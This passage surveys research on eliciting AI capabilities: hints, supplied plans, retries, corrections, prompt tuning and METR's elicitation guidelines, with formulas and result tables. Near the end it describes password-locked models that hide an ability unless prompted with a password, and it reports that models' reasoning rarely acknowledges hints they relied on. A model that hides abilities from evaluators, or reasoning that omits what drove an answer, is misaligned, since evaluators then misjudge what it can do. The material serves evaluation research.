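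Roig then made the same changes to a harder task that asked for six facts, and added a note that zero could be a legitimate answer. The average rose only from 5.8 to 7.3. The benchmark's strongest model, a version of Qwen3 235B, fell from 70% to 57% over two sets of runs, while an earlier version of the same model improved.

Roig traced the fall to two changes in behaviour. The model capitalised values as databases often do ("Active"), although the instructions had them in lower case, and these errors rose by 13–16%. It also stopped looking up sample values to check its assumptions altogether, which it had done in 15 of 480 runs without the hints, nearly always successfully. Those 15 runs could account for only about 3 of the 12 or 13 points lost, so the capitalisation errors probably caused most of the drop.

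A poor starting point can have the same effect. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), where agents play video games as fast as possible, agents did better when they planned their own routes than when they started from a recording of a slow run.

An agent that used information perfectly would never do worse on average with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. Real agents tend to follow what they are given, even when it is unhelpful, so they may score lower with help than without it, contrary to a common assumption. If a model fails with an expert guiding it, the evaluator still has to run it without the expert before concluding that it can't do the task.

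### Hints as a measuring scale

Hints can nevertheless have very regular effects when an experimenter controls how much help they give and averages over many problems. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use hints to solve a forecasting problem. Developers like to predict a large model's test score from the scores of smaller, cheaper models. On a hard test, the small models all score about zero, which leaves no trend to extend, but with hints they score above zero.

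The hint level, H, starts at 0 for the original test. The paper sets it in three ways.

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words remain.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence the choice of each word as the tested model writes. H is the weight on the teacher's preferences and can go above 1.

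For truncation, the researchers reworded the solutions to remove the final answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics) and part of Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). The models included Delphi, a series trained with the same recipe but twelve different amounts of compute, and four families of released Qwen and Gemma models.

One formula with six fitted numbers describes each family under each type of hint:

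accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of the model's training compute or size, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A is the accuracy at which the curve levels off at the top, L is its lower end, and F is a floor for models whose ability is too low to measure. Since C and H appear only in a sum, a given increase in H always has the same effect as a fixed increase in C. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, for example, showing the model another quarter of the solution (raising H by 0.25) would add 2 to the sum, and so would using ten times the training compute (raising C by 1).

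To forecast a large model's score, van Adrichem and colleagues fit the formula to the small models at every hint level, then set H to 0 and C to the large model's size. This cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the case where the two methods differed most, an ordinary forecast from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models gave the largest a score of nearly 100%. Its true score was 12%, and the hinted forecast was 3 points off. With logit mixing, a forecast from Delphi models trained on at most a thousandth of the largest one's compute came within 3 points of its score of 25.9%, while the ordinary forecast was 13 points too low.

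Hinted scores therefore predict unhinted ones for larger models in the same family. However, the large models already existed and the researchers held their scores back from the fit, which is a weaker test than predicting models nobody has trained yet. Some of the accuracy also came from averaging two methods. When the Delphi forecasts extended beyond ten times the compute, masking alone gave figures well below the actual values and truncation alone gave figures well above them. These errors may not offset each other elsewhere. Logit mixing didn't rely on averaging with another method, but it needed several training runs at each size. With only the original runs, mostly one per size, its average error tripled to about 10 points.

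The hint level is also only a rough measure of help, even though it is written as a decimal. Scores rose steadily under masking, but under truncation they barely changed until the model had seen most of the solution, so half a solution did not provide half the help. A hint is also useful only to a model that can follow it. Delphi models below a certain size scored at most 12% even when shown the entire solution except the answer.

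An evaluator can use such a curve to work out what one model would have done alone only when its unaided success rate is well above the floor. In the logit-mixing fit for Delphi the floor was 2.5%, and below it the formula gives the same figure at any hint level, so it can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts from one that succeeds once in 5,000. The method also requires a set of problems with worked solutions, which an evaluator looking at a single long project won't have.

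Ranking weak models is easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested seven models that scored below 1% on AIME and seven that scored 1.7–3% on Humanity's Last Exam. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five or six unhinted attempts. On AIME, the ranking was most accurate when the hint showed 70% of the solution and much less accurate when it showed all of it, presumably because the test then measured how well models could read a solution.

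### Supplying the plan

Decomposition is harder to vary than a worked solution, because a person who splits up a task can easily split it wrongly or reveal a fact. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by preparing a plan for each of 1,433 factual questions and checking every plan by hand. For the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the plan is to list the founding members, name their capitals, and pick the northernmost.

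Nine models answered from memory in three conditions: with the question alone, with the question and the full plan, and with the steps given one at a time, earlier answers filled in and the original question hidden. The table gives accuracy on two of the six question sets.

| Model | Question set | Question alone | Change with full plan | Change with one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bamboogle | 21.3% | +18.5 | +26.7 |
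| Qwen2.5 72B | Bamboogle | 31.7% | +26.8 | +29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bamboogle | 83.7% | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Bamboogle | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 9.2% | +7.0 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MuSiQue | 23.0% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MuSiQue | 37.2% | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | MuSiQue | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |

Smaller models gained a lot from the plan, at least on some sets, while the strongest models gained little or did worse. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already make such plans internally. The losses in the step-by-step condition may have a simpler cause, since a wrong early answer carries forward and the model can't see the original question to notice the error.

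The full-plan condition also included a few worked examples, which confounds the comparison. The examples probably don't explain much of the gain, because gains were about as large in the step-by-step condition. The lack of a condition in which the model wrote its own plan first is a more serious problem. Some of the smaller models' gain may have come from working in stages, which a general instruction could have achieved, rather than from the supplied plan. Separating an elicitor's contribution from good prompting requires comparing the supplied plan with one the model writes itself.

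The wording of these questions almost fully specifies the plan, whereas the question in the payroll example gave no indication of the steps. These results therefore don't show that decomposition no longer helps strong models.

An evaluator can also use a second model to control how much help the tested model gets. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) uses an "interviewer" model that has the solution to a programming task. Given the tested model's output and the requirements it hasn't yet met, the interviewer gives the smallest hint it predicts will help. The tested model revises its program, and this repeats until the program meets every requirement or the rounds run out. Because the hints are feedback during a run, the amount of help depends on the tested model's progress and isn't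 known in advance.

The 55 tasks came from an existing benchmark, DevAI. With hints from one interviewer, GPT-4.1-mini, OpenAI's o4-mini improved enough to finish ahead of every other model tested. GPT-4.1-mini got worse when it received hints itself. Most models gained very little from a weaker interviewer, GPT-4o-mini. A model's curve therefore depends on which model writes the hints, even when the instructions for writing them stay the same.

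Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that single-attempt tests severely underestimate what models can do, but their example of a hint gives reason for doubt because it supplies most of the answer to the requirement it addresses. The hint names the dataset to load, the function for loading it and the exact configuration, and it refers the model to the reference solution. The most consistent gains were in finding datasets and setting up the software environment, where a model mainly lacks a fact that the interviewer can supply. The comparison also has no condition in which the model revises its work the same number of times without hints, so it can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of the hints.

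### Hints that leave no trace

In all these experiments the researchers knew which runs had hints. *Unspoken Hints* shows that someone reading a transcript afterwards cannot reliably tell from the model's written reasoning whether a hint mattered. The researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, either as the opinion of an eminent professor or as a line marked "restricted data" that seemed to have been left in by mistake. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

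On AIME problems, GPT-4o got 18% right unaided, 48% with the professor's answer and 71% with the leaked line, so the leak supplied its answers to about half the problems. It acknowledged the professor in 4% of its answers and the leak in 3%. Gemini 2 Flash's score rose from 68% to 94% with the professor's answer, and none of its reasoning acknowledged the source.

Models acknowledged hints much more often when the hint was an equation to work out. On the two easier mathematics sets, they acknowledged correct hints of this kind more than 80% of the time, perhaps because it is hard to evaluate an expression without writing it down. On AIME, GPT-4o acknowledged them in only 13–14% of answers. Both models are old, and the rates may differ in current ones.

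A complete transcript still contains the hint, so a reader who recognises it as a hint can take it into account. Much help is harder to notice, such as a file name that reveals the fault, a comment left in the code, or a tool that happens to return the answer. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention such help, that is weak evidence that the help made no difference. Running the task again without the suspected hint is a far better test.

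### Being shown where to look

A 2026 dispute about software security concerned one kind of hint, the location of the flaw. Anthropic had publicized serious flaws that its model Claude Mythos found in widely used software, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. AISLE, a company that finds flaws with AI, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected the flagship flaw in another system, FreeBSD. AISLE concluded that much of the ability was already widely available.

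Critics replied that much of the small models' success came from being given isolated code. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the models also had very detailed context, including a description of the kind of flaw to look for. Picking one function out of 10,000 can provide up to 13 bits of information, by the measure in the previous section. A test by another security company, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, partly supports the critics. It varied how much code the models had to search. Results on whole files were mixed, but when the models saw only the faulty function, the best open model matched the leading ones in most of its attempts.

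AISLE answers that nobody has to know where to look if looking is cheap. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to search, as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports. AISLE later described a scanning program that reproduced one of the Mythos findings without anyone steering it to the right code. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort limits the claim to finding and fixing flaws, not writing attacks that exploit them.

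Whether cheap searching works depends on how often a model flags sound code, which the isolated-code test can't measure. The security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models which detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has already been repaired, and that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos did the same. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one flaw, and a model always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of sound functions. Scanning everything would produce about 500 false alarms along with the real one. If a human expert then picks out the real one, the expert has supplied most of the information about where the flaw is.

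## Experiments on corrections, retries and selection

Rejecting a model's answer and asking for another can help it as much as giving it hints or a plan beforehand. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that this help can amount to doing the model's reasoning for it. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until the model produces it. The model only guesses, and the person steers it, perhaps unknowingly, as the questioners of Hans the horse did. In his view, the person then deserves the credit for any success.

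When a model succeeds through repeated prompting, he asks whether a person or a program wrote the follow-up prompts, who certified the final answer, and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or only told the model to try again.

Kambhampati also believes, more broadly, that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training text and do not reason at all. He cites tests in which GPT-4 solved about 30% of block-stacking planning problems. Its score collapsed when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, which does not affect ordinary planning programs. His point about credit does not depend on this broader view, and the later evidence on the two claims is very different.

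### GPT-4 and graph colouring

The early experiments used problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A short program can check an answer by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to colour 100 such networks, each with 10 to 17 points. It coloured 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. The researchers then allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checking program. The feedback was either a bare statement that the answer was wrong, the first error, or a list of every error. All three kinds brought the score to nearly 40%, with no significant difference between them. The researchers also tried drawing 15 separate answers to the original question,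 without feedback, and using the program to pick out any correct one, and the score was again 40%.

GPT-4 therefore seemed to benefit from more attempts and a reliable judge, not from the content of the judge's feedback. The help amounted to log₂(40/16), or about 1.3 bits, by the measure introduced earlier.

When GPT-4 judged its own answers, only 1 of the 100 final colourings was correct, although it had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the conversations. In 39 of these, it wrongly reported clashes and went on to a wrong answer. In the other, it produced the correct colouring in the last round. If a program had stopped each conversation at the first correct colouring, the same transcripts would have scored 40%. A person who only decided when to stop could have raised the score by the same amount.

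*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to two more kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 problems of each type.

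| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker names first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker lists all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checker picks from 15 answers | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Commonest of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

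In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Picking from 25 answers reached only 72%, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback made very little difference, which is true of the other three columns of results but not of Blocksworld.

Blocksworld is also the only task on which self-criticism helped. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct Blocksworld plans, compared with 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so self-criticism on the last two tasks would make it discard most of its correct answers.

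### Knowing when to stop

Some published reports of self-correction had depended on the same kind of judge. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier experiments had used oracle feedback, meaning that they used the true answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without this feedback on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

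| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping once correct | Two revisions, no stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the stop signal, revision cannot lower accuracy, because right answers are never revised. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, two blind guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. Blind guessing with the stop signal would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, almost as high as its own revisions did. It would have raised GPT-4 to 91%, higher than its own revisions did.

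Huang and colleagues found two other ways to overrate correction. One is to compare several revised answers with a single unrevised one. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The other is to start from a poor prompt. Earlier researchers had tested models on writing text that had to include given words, but had put some of the requirements only in the follow-up prompt. In a rerun, revision appeared to raise the score from 53% to 61%. When Huang and colleagues stated all the requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 82% and revision lowered it to 75%, so the apparent benefit of correction had come from under-elicitation in the original first prompt.

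### Twenty attempts at 10%

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But somebody has to choose one of the 20 answers, and a random choice is right only 10% of the time. A person who always recognises a right answer raises the success rate from 10% to 88%. That is a gain of log₂(0.88/0.10), or about 3.1 bits, out of a maximum of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for one choice among 20.

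The 88% applies to a single problem, not to a test on which the model averages 10%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, 10 attempts would have included a right answer for 96% of them. They did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With far more attempts, the model found a right answer for 98% of the problems. Choosing its most common answer still solved only about 43%, because voting fails when a wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

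Checkers also make mistakes. Iyengar derives the chance of ending with a right answer when the evaluator picks at random from the N attempts that a checker has screened:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the chance that an attempt passes the checker, and a is the chance that it passes and is right. If the model is right 10% of the time, and the checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then a is 0.1 and s is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145. Twenty attempts then give a 66% chance of success, compared with 88% with a perfect checker. More attempts can't raise that chance above a/s, which is 69%.

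The limit falls quickly as problems get harder. If the model were right only 1% of the time, the same checker would cap success at 17%, since most of the answers that passed would be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in practice. When human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. An answer that passes on the 200th attempt is therefore more suspect than one that passes on the first, but readers can't tell the two apart if the evaluator reports only that the answer passed.

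### When checking is free

Some checkers take very little effort to run and require no knowledge of the answer. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with what it should be. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a model can run such a checker itself, the checker is part of the scaffold and can be used to select answers without a person. The results of the model and checker together are good evidence of what the model can do for any user with the same tools.

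Tests are free in this sense only if they exist before anyone knows the solution. In the payroll example, the company's existing tests might all pass because none covers the night the clocks went back. An elicitor who adds a test for that night gives the model a task-specific hint. A benchmark's hidden tests encode the right answer, so letting an agent retry until it passes them gives it oracle feedback.

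A proof assistant doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that uses models to check this. One model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and the system compares the translation with the original. The comparison is necessary because models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one they were given.

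*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a checker of complete answers need not provide any information about which partial answer to continue. An expert who steers a proof halfway through can therefore supply information that a proof assistant checking the finished proof may not.

For many tasks, such as judging an experimental design or a proof in ordinary prose, only an expert can check the result. An expert who selects among a model's answers therefore contributes something most users could not. Kambhampati adds that models are easily mistaken for good critics on such tasks, because no program exists to expose their errors. Consulting several models instead of an expert only partly solves the problem, since their mistakes overlap. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

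### What a critic needs to know

GPT-4 made little use of detailed feedback outside Blocksworld, but later models do better. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models revise wrong answers up to ten times. In one condition, the models were told only that their answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and explained the mistake to them. A filter removed the final answer from its explanations but left the intermediate steps.

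On AIME problems, the explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score from 47% to 73% and Llama 4 Scout's by 33 points, so the finding that the content of feedback hardly matters does not carry over to these models. This strengthens Kambhampati's warning, because a model that uses corrections well gives a knowledgeable corrector more influence over the result. The models still did not use the feedback fully. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, Maverick reached only 86% when told just that it was wrong, although it would have reached 100% if it had never repeated a rejected option.

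A critic can be useful because it has instructions on how to criticise or because it has seen the solution. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed the actions of three smaller ones and wrote a critique and a better action for each mistake. Its instructions were either minimal or a detailed guide to what counts as a mistake. It worked either with or without privileged information: the correct actions, the customer's hidden situation and the marking criteria.

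The researchers then trained the smaller models on the critiques and better actions, and tested them on new tasks with no critic present.

| Critic's instructions | Critic saw the solution | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (untrained) | – | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Minimal | No | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| Detailed | No | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Minimal | Yes | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
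| Detailed | Yes | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

Taking the solution away from a critic with detailed instructions lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, while taking the detailed instructions away from a critic with the solution lowered them by only 2.7. Knowing the answer therefore mattered more than knowing how to criticise, although even a critic with neither the solution nor detailed instructions improved all three models.

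The experiment measures what makes a good teacher, which differs somewhat from what makes a critic influential when it corrects a model during a test. The critic in the experiment never saw the test tasks, so it could not have passed on their answers. A critic that comments during a test can pass on answers, so its knowledge might matter much more. The better actions also complicate the comparison, because seeing the solution presumably improved them as well as the critiques. An evaluator could settle the question for live correction by using the same four conditions during a test, without the training.

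### How well models now correct themselves

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) replies directly to the Blocksworld experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro criticised its own plans and revised them up to ten times with no outside feedback. On problems with three to five blocks, its score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan. Replacing the self-criticism with a perfect checker gave 91.5%, so the model's own judgement produced nearly all of the improvement that perfect checking did.

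Most of the gain came from how the request for criticism was worded. On somewhat larger problems, the model started at about 56%. It reached 80% when the prompt restated the rules and told it to go through the plan action by action, checking whether each was allowed and writing down the result. With a bare request to verify the plan, it reached only 57.5%. The full prompt is only a general instruction, so some of the earlier failures at self-correction may have been due to under-elicitation.

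Newer models also correct themselves on some tasks without such detailed guidance. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revisit their answers without saying whether they were right. The biggest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions and whose answers are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On these puzzles, revision made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases.

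Results were weaker where answers were harder to check. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains on expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 1 to 7 points. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over the same number of fresh answers, so Huang's objection about unequal numbers of attempts still applies.

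Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often appear to check themselves unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of them on mathematics problems. After a model wrote its first candidate answer, more than 90% of its later checks left that answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This checking added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to the final score. These figures leave out any slips that a model caught before its first answer, so they probably understate self-correction. They also weaken the claim that the model guesses while somebody else selects, because most of the models' success came from their first answers.

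Research mathematics is a harder test, since nobody knows the answer beforehand. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some model instances write proofs and others check them. Experts supplied 18 unsolved research problems and gave no guidance during the runs. In one configuration, where GPT-5.5 did both the writing and the checking, the checkers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. An early version that also used a single model for both jobs let more errors through, even though the checker worked in a separate session. The later version checks the problem statement, the citations and the logic in separate stages.

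Seventeen out of 17 is a good record, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%. The record also does not show how many correct proofs the checkers rejected. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes subtle gaps as a critical weakness when such systems judge their own long proofs. Even so, the system solved five of the 18 problems, and nobody could have steered it towards the answers because nobody knew them. These results do not fit Kambhampati's broader claim that models only retrieve and cannot usefully check their own work.

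His point about credit still holds, because it concerns what an experiment can establish, not how good the model is. If somebody who knows the answer decides when to stop, we can't tell from a success whether the model or the person recognised the answer. An evaluator can separate these possibilities by sending the same follow-up message a fixed number of times, whether or not the model is right, and then asking the model to choose its final answer from all those it has given. Scoring only the last reply could make a capable model look weak, because repeated requests to reconsider can lead a model to abandon a right answer.

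## Accounting for prompt-engineering effort

An elicitor can also help a model before the test begins, while writing the prompt. The usual method is to write a prompt, run the tasks, read the failures, rewrite the prompt, and report the score of whichever version did best. Even if every sentence in the final prompt is a general instruction, the elicitor kept those sentences because they improved the score on these particular tasks, so information about the tasks has leaked into the prompt. The model will probably do worse on tasks that nobody tuned the prompt for.

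### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose an elicitor tries 20 equally good prompts on a test of 100 questions, and with any of them the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 59% on this test, but it would average 50% on new questions.

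The size of this error depends on the number of prompts and questions. The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, when the true accuracy is 50% and the scores are independent.

| Equally good prompts tried | 25 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

In practice the scores are not independent, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt. Suppose the model gets half of the 100 questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time. Its true accuracy is still 50%, but chance affects its score much less, and the best of 20 prompts scores only about 4 points too high. In general, if the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ (0.81 in this example), the excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

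Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winning prompt is usually both better and luckier than average. A reader who sees only its score can't tell how much of its lead is luck.

Choosing one of 20 prompts from a fixed list conveys at most about 4.3 bits about the test questions. An elicitor who looks at each result before writing the next prompt can pass on far more. On a 100-question test, the total score has 101 possible values, so each look at it can reveal up to 6.7 bits, and a list of failed questions can reveal up to 100 bits. The possible leak therefore depends on how often the elicitor looked at test results and how detailed they were.

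### "True few-shot" learning

In 2021 Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho raised a related objection in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. Researchers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out that earlier work had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. They reserved "true few-shot learning" for cases where no labelled examples beyond the handful are available, and tested two ways of choosing a prompt under that limit. On average, both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with the extra examples.

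A prompt chosen with hundreds of extra labelled examples may really be better, and may score just as well on fresh questions. The objection is that some of the improvement credited to the model came from the examples. Testing on fresh questions corrects for prompts that scored well by luck, but it doesn't show how much the examples helped, so an evaluator also has to report how many labelled tasks were used to choose the prompt.

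### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

The standard remedy for luck is to tune prompts on a development set and keep a separate test set for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks three ways. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on about 70–80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen during tuning for a final run.

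These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they make the final score imprecise. If an evaluator with 100 questions holds back 25 for the final test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard deviation of 10 points. The split replaces an error that always raises the score with one of about the same size that can raise or lower it. The second kind is preferable because an evaluator can report it as a margin of error and reduce it by adding questions.

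Splitting also doesn't settle whether every model should get the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all outputs by the same criteria, but to decide how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. But if a developer spends weeks tuning prompts for its own model and runs its competitors' models on a default prompt, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

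### METR's guidelines

On long tasks, an agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. In 2024 METR published guidelines for eliciting models' capabilities on such tasks. They aim to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The guidelines therefore let evaluators repair some failures by hand, even on the test set, and sort failures into three kinds to determine which ones can be repaired.

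| Kind of failure | What defines it | Examples | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Repair it |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it |
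| Trade-off | An easy fix here that might cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browsing tool can't read a particular website | Repair it, or work on it beforehand and leave whatever remains |

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The evaluators give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. If they have several versions, they use the one that performs best.
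2. They run the development set and find the main causes of failure. They fix the spurious ones and make a good-faith attempt to reduce the others through training or a better scaffold.
3. They repeat this until they have dealt with every spurious failure. They must also have dealt with all the other major types, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.
4. They run the test set and read every run that fell short of the best possible score.
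5. Where a test run failed for a spurious reason, they fix the cause and run the task again, patch the problem and continue from that point, or simply count the run as a success. They leave the remaining failures alone.
6. They report why each failed run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

The first step can bring back the problem of the 20 prompts, unless the evaluators choose the best version on the development set. The guidelines are also inconsistent about real failures. According to the summary, evaluators should not correct them on the test set, but the detailed steps allow it for any type of failure they decided during development to patch.

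METR counts a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if the evaluator could fix it by adding a few generally applicable facts to every prompt, such as today's date or how the scaffold's tools work. If the missing fact matters only to particular tasks, the failure is real and the evaluator must leave it uncorrected. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a general instruction and a task-specific hint. In the payroll example, the elicitor could explain how the file-search tool works but could not mention the clocks.

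However, an elicitor who has just watched the model fail on the payroll task could add "look for irregularities in dates and times" to every prompt. This sounds like general advice and wouldn't do any harm on the other tasks, but it would be there because of the payroll task. Whether it passes as generally applicable might depend on how strict the reviewer is. Fixing the wording before anyone opens the test set is a firmer safeguard, but METR partly gives it up by allowing repairs at test time.

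Repairs can also inflate the score. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of success, and an evaluator wrongly classes a fifth of the failures as spurious and reruns them. Half of the reruns succeed, which raises the score from 50% to 55%. Counting an unfinished run as a success is riskier still, since the model might have failed later for a real reason.

METR was more worried about underestimating a model, because a developer might want a dangerous one to look weak. The guidelines therefore forbid evaluators from using their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. Evaluators may discard a suspicious success by changing the task and running it again only if there is a clear bug, or if people retested on the task now find it much easier than before. These rules suit a safety team that wants to know what a model could be made to do, but they make the score a less suitable measure of what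 the model did alone.

Evaluators can partly check for both errors. If the score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, the prompts or scaffold may fit the development tasks too closely. METR suggests testing whether a less closely fitted agent does better on the test set. To check for under-elicitation, evaluators can run their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should uncover the ability without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) uses such models to compare elicitation techniques. Prompting was enough to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the most robustly locked models. A safety team that tries only prompts may therefore miss an ability, however long it spends on them.

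When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and its *Resources* page lists the material as a beta, version 0.1. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures by hand could take a lot of work. It also acknowledged that evaluators would overestimate a model if they mistook real failures for spurious ones.

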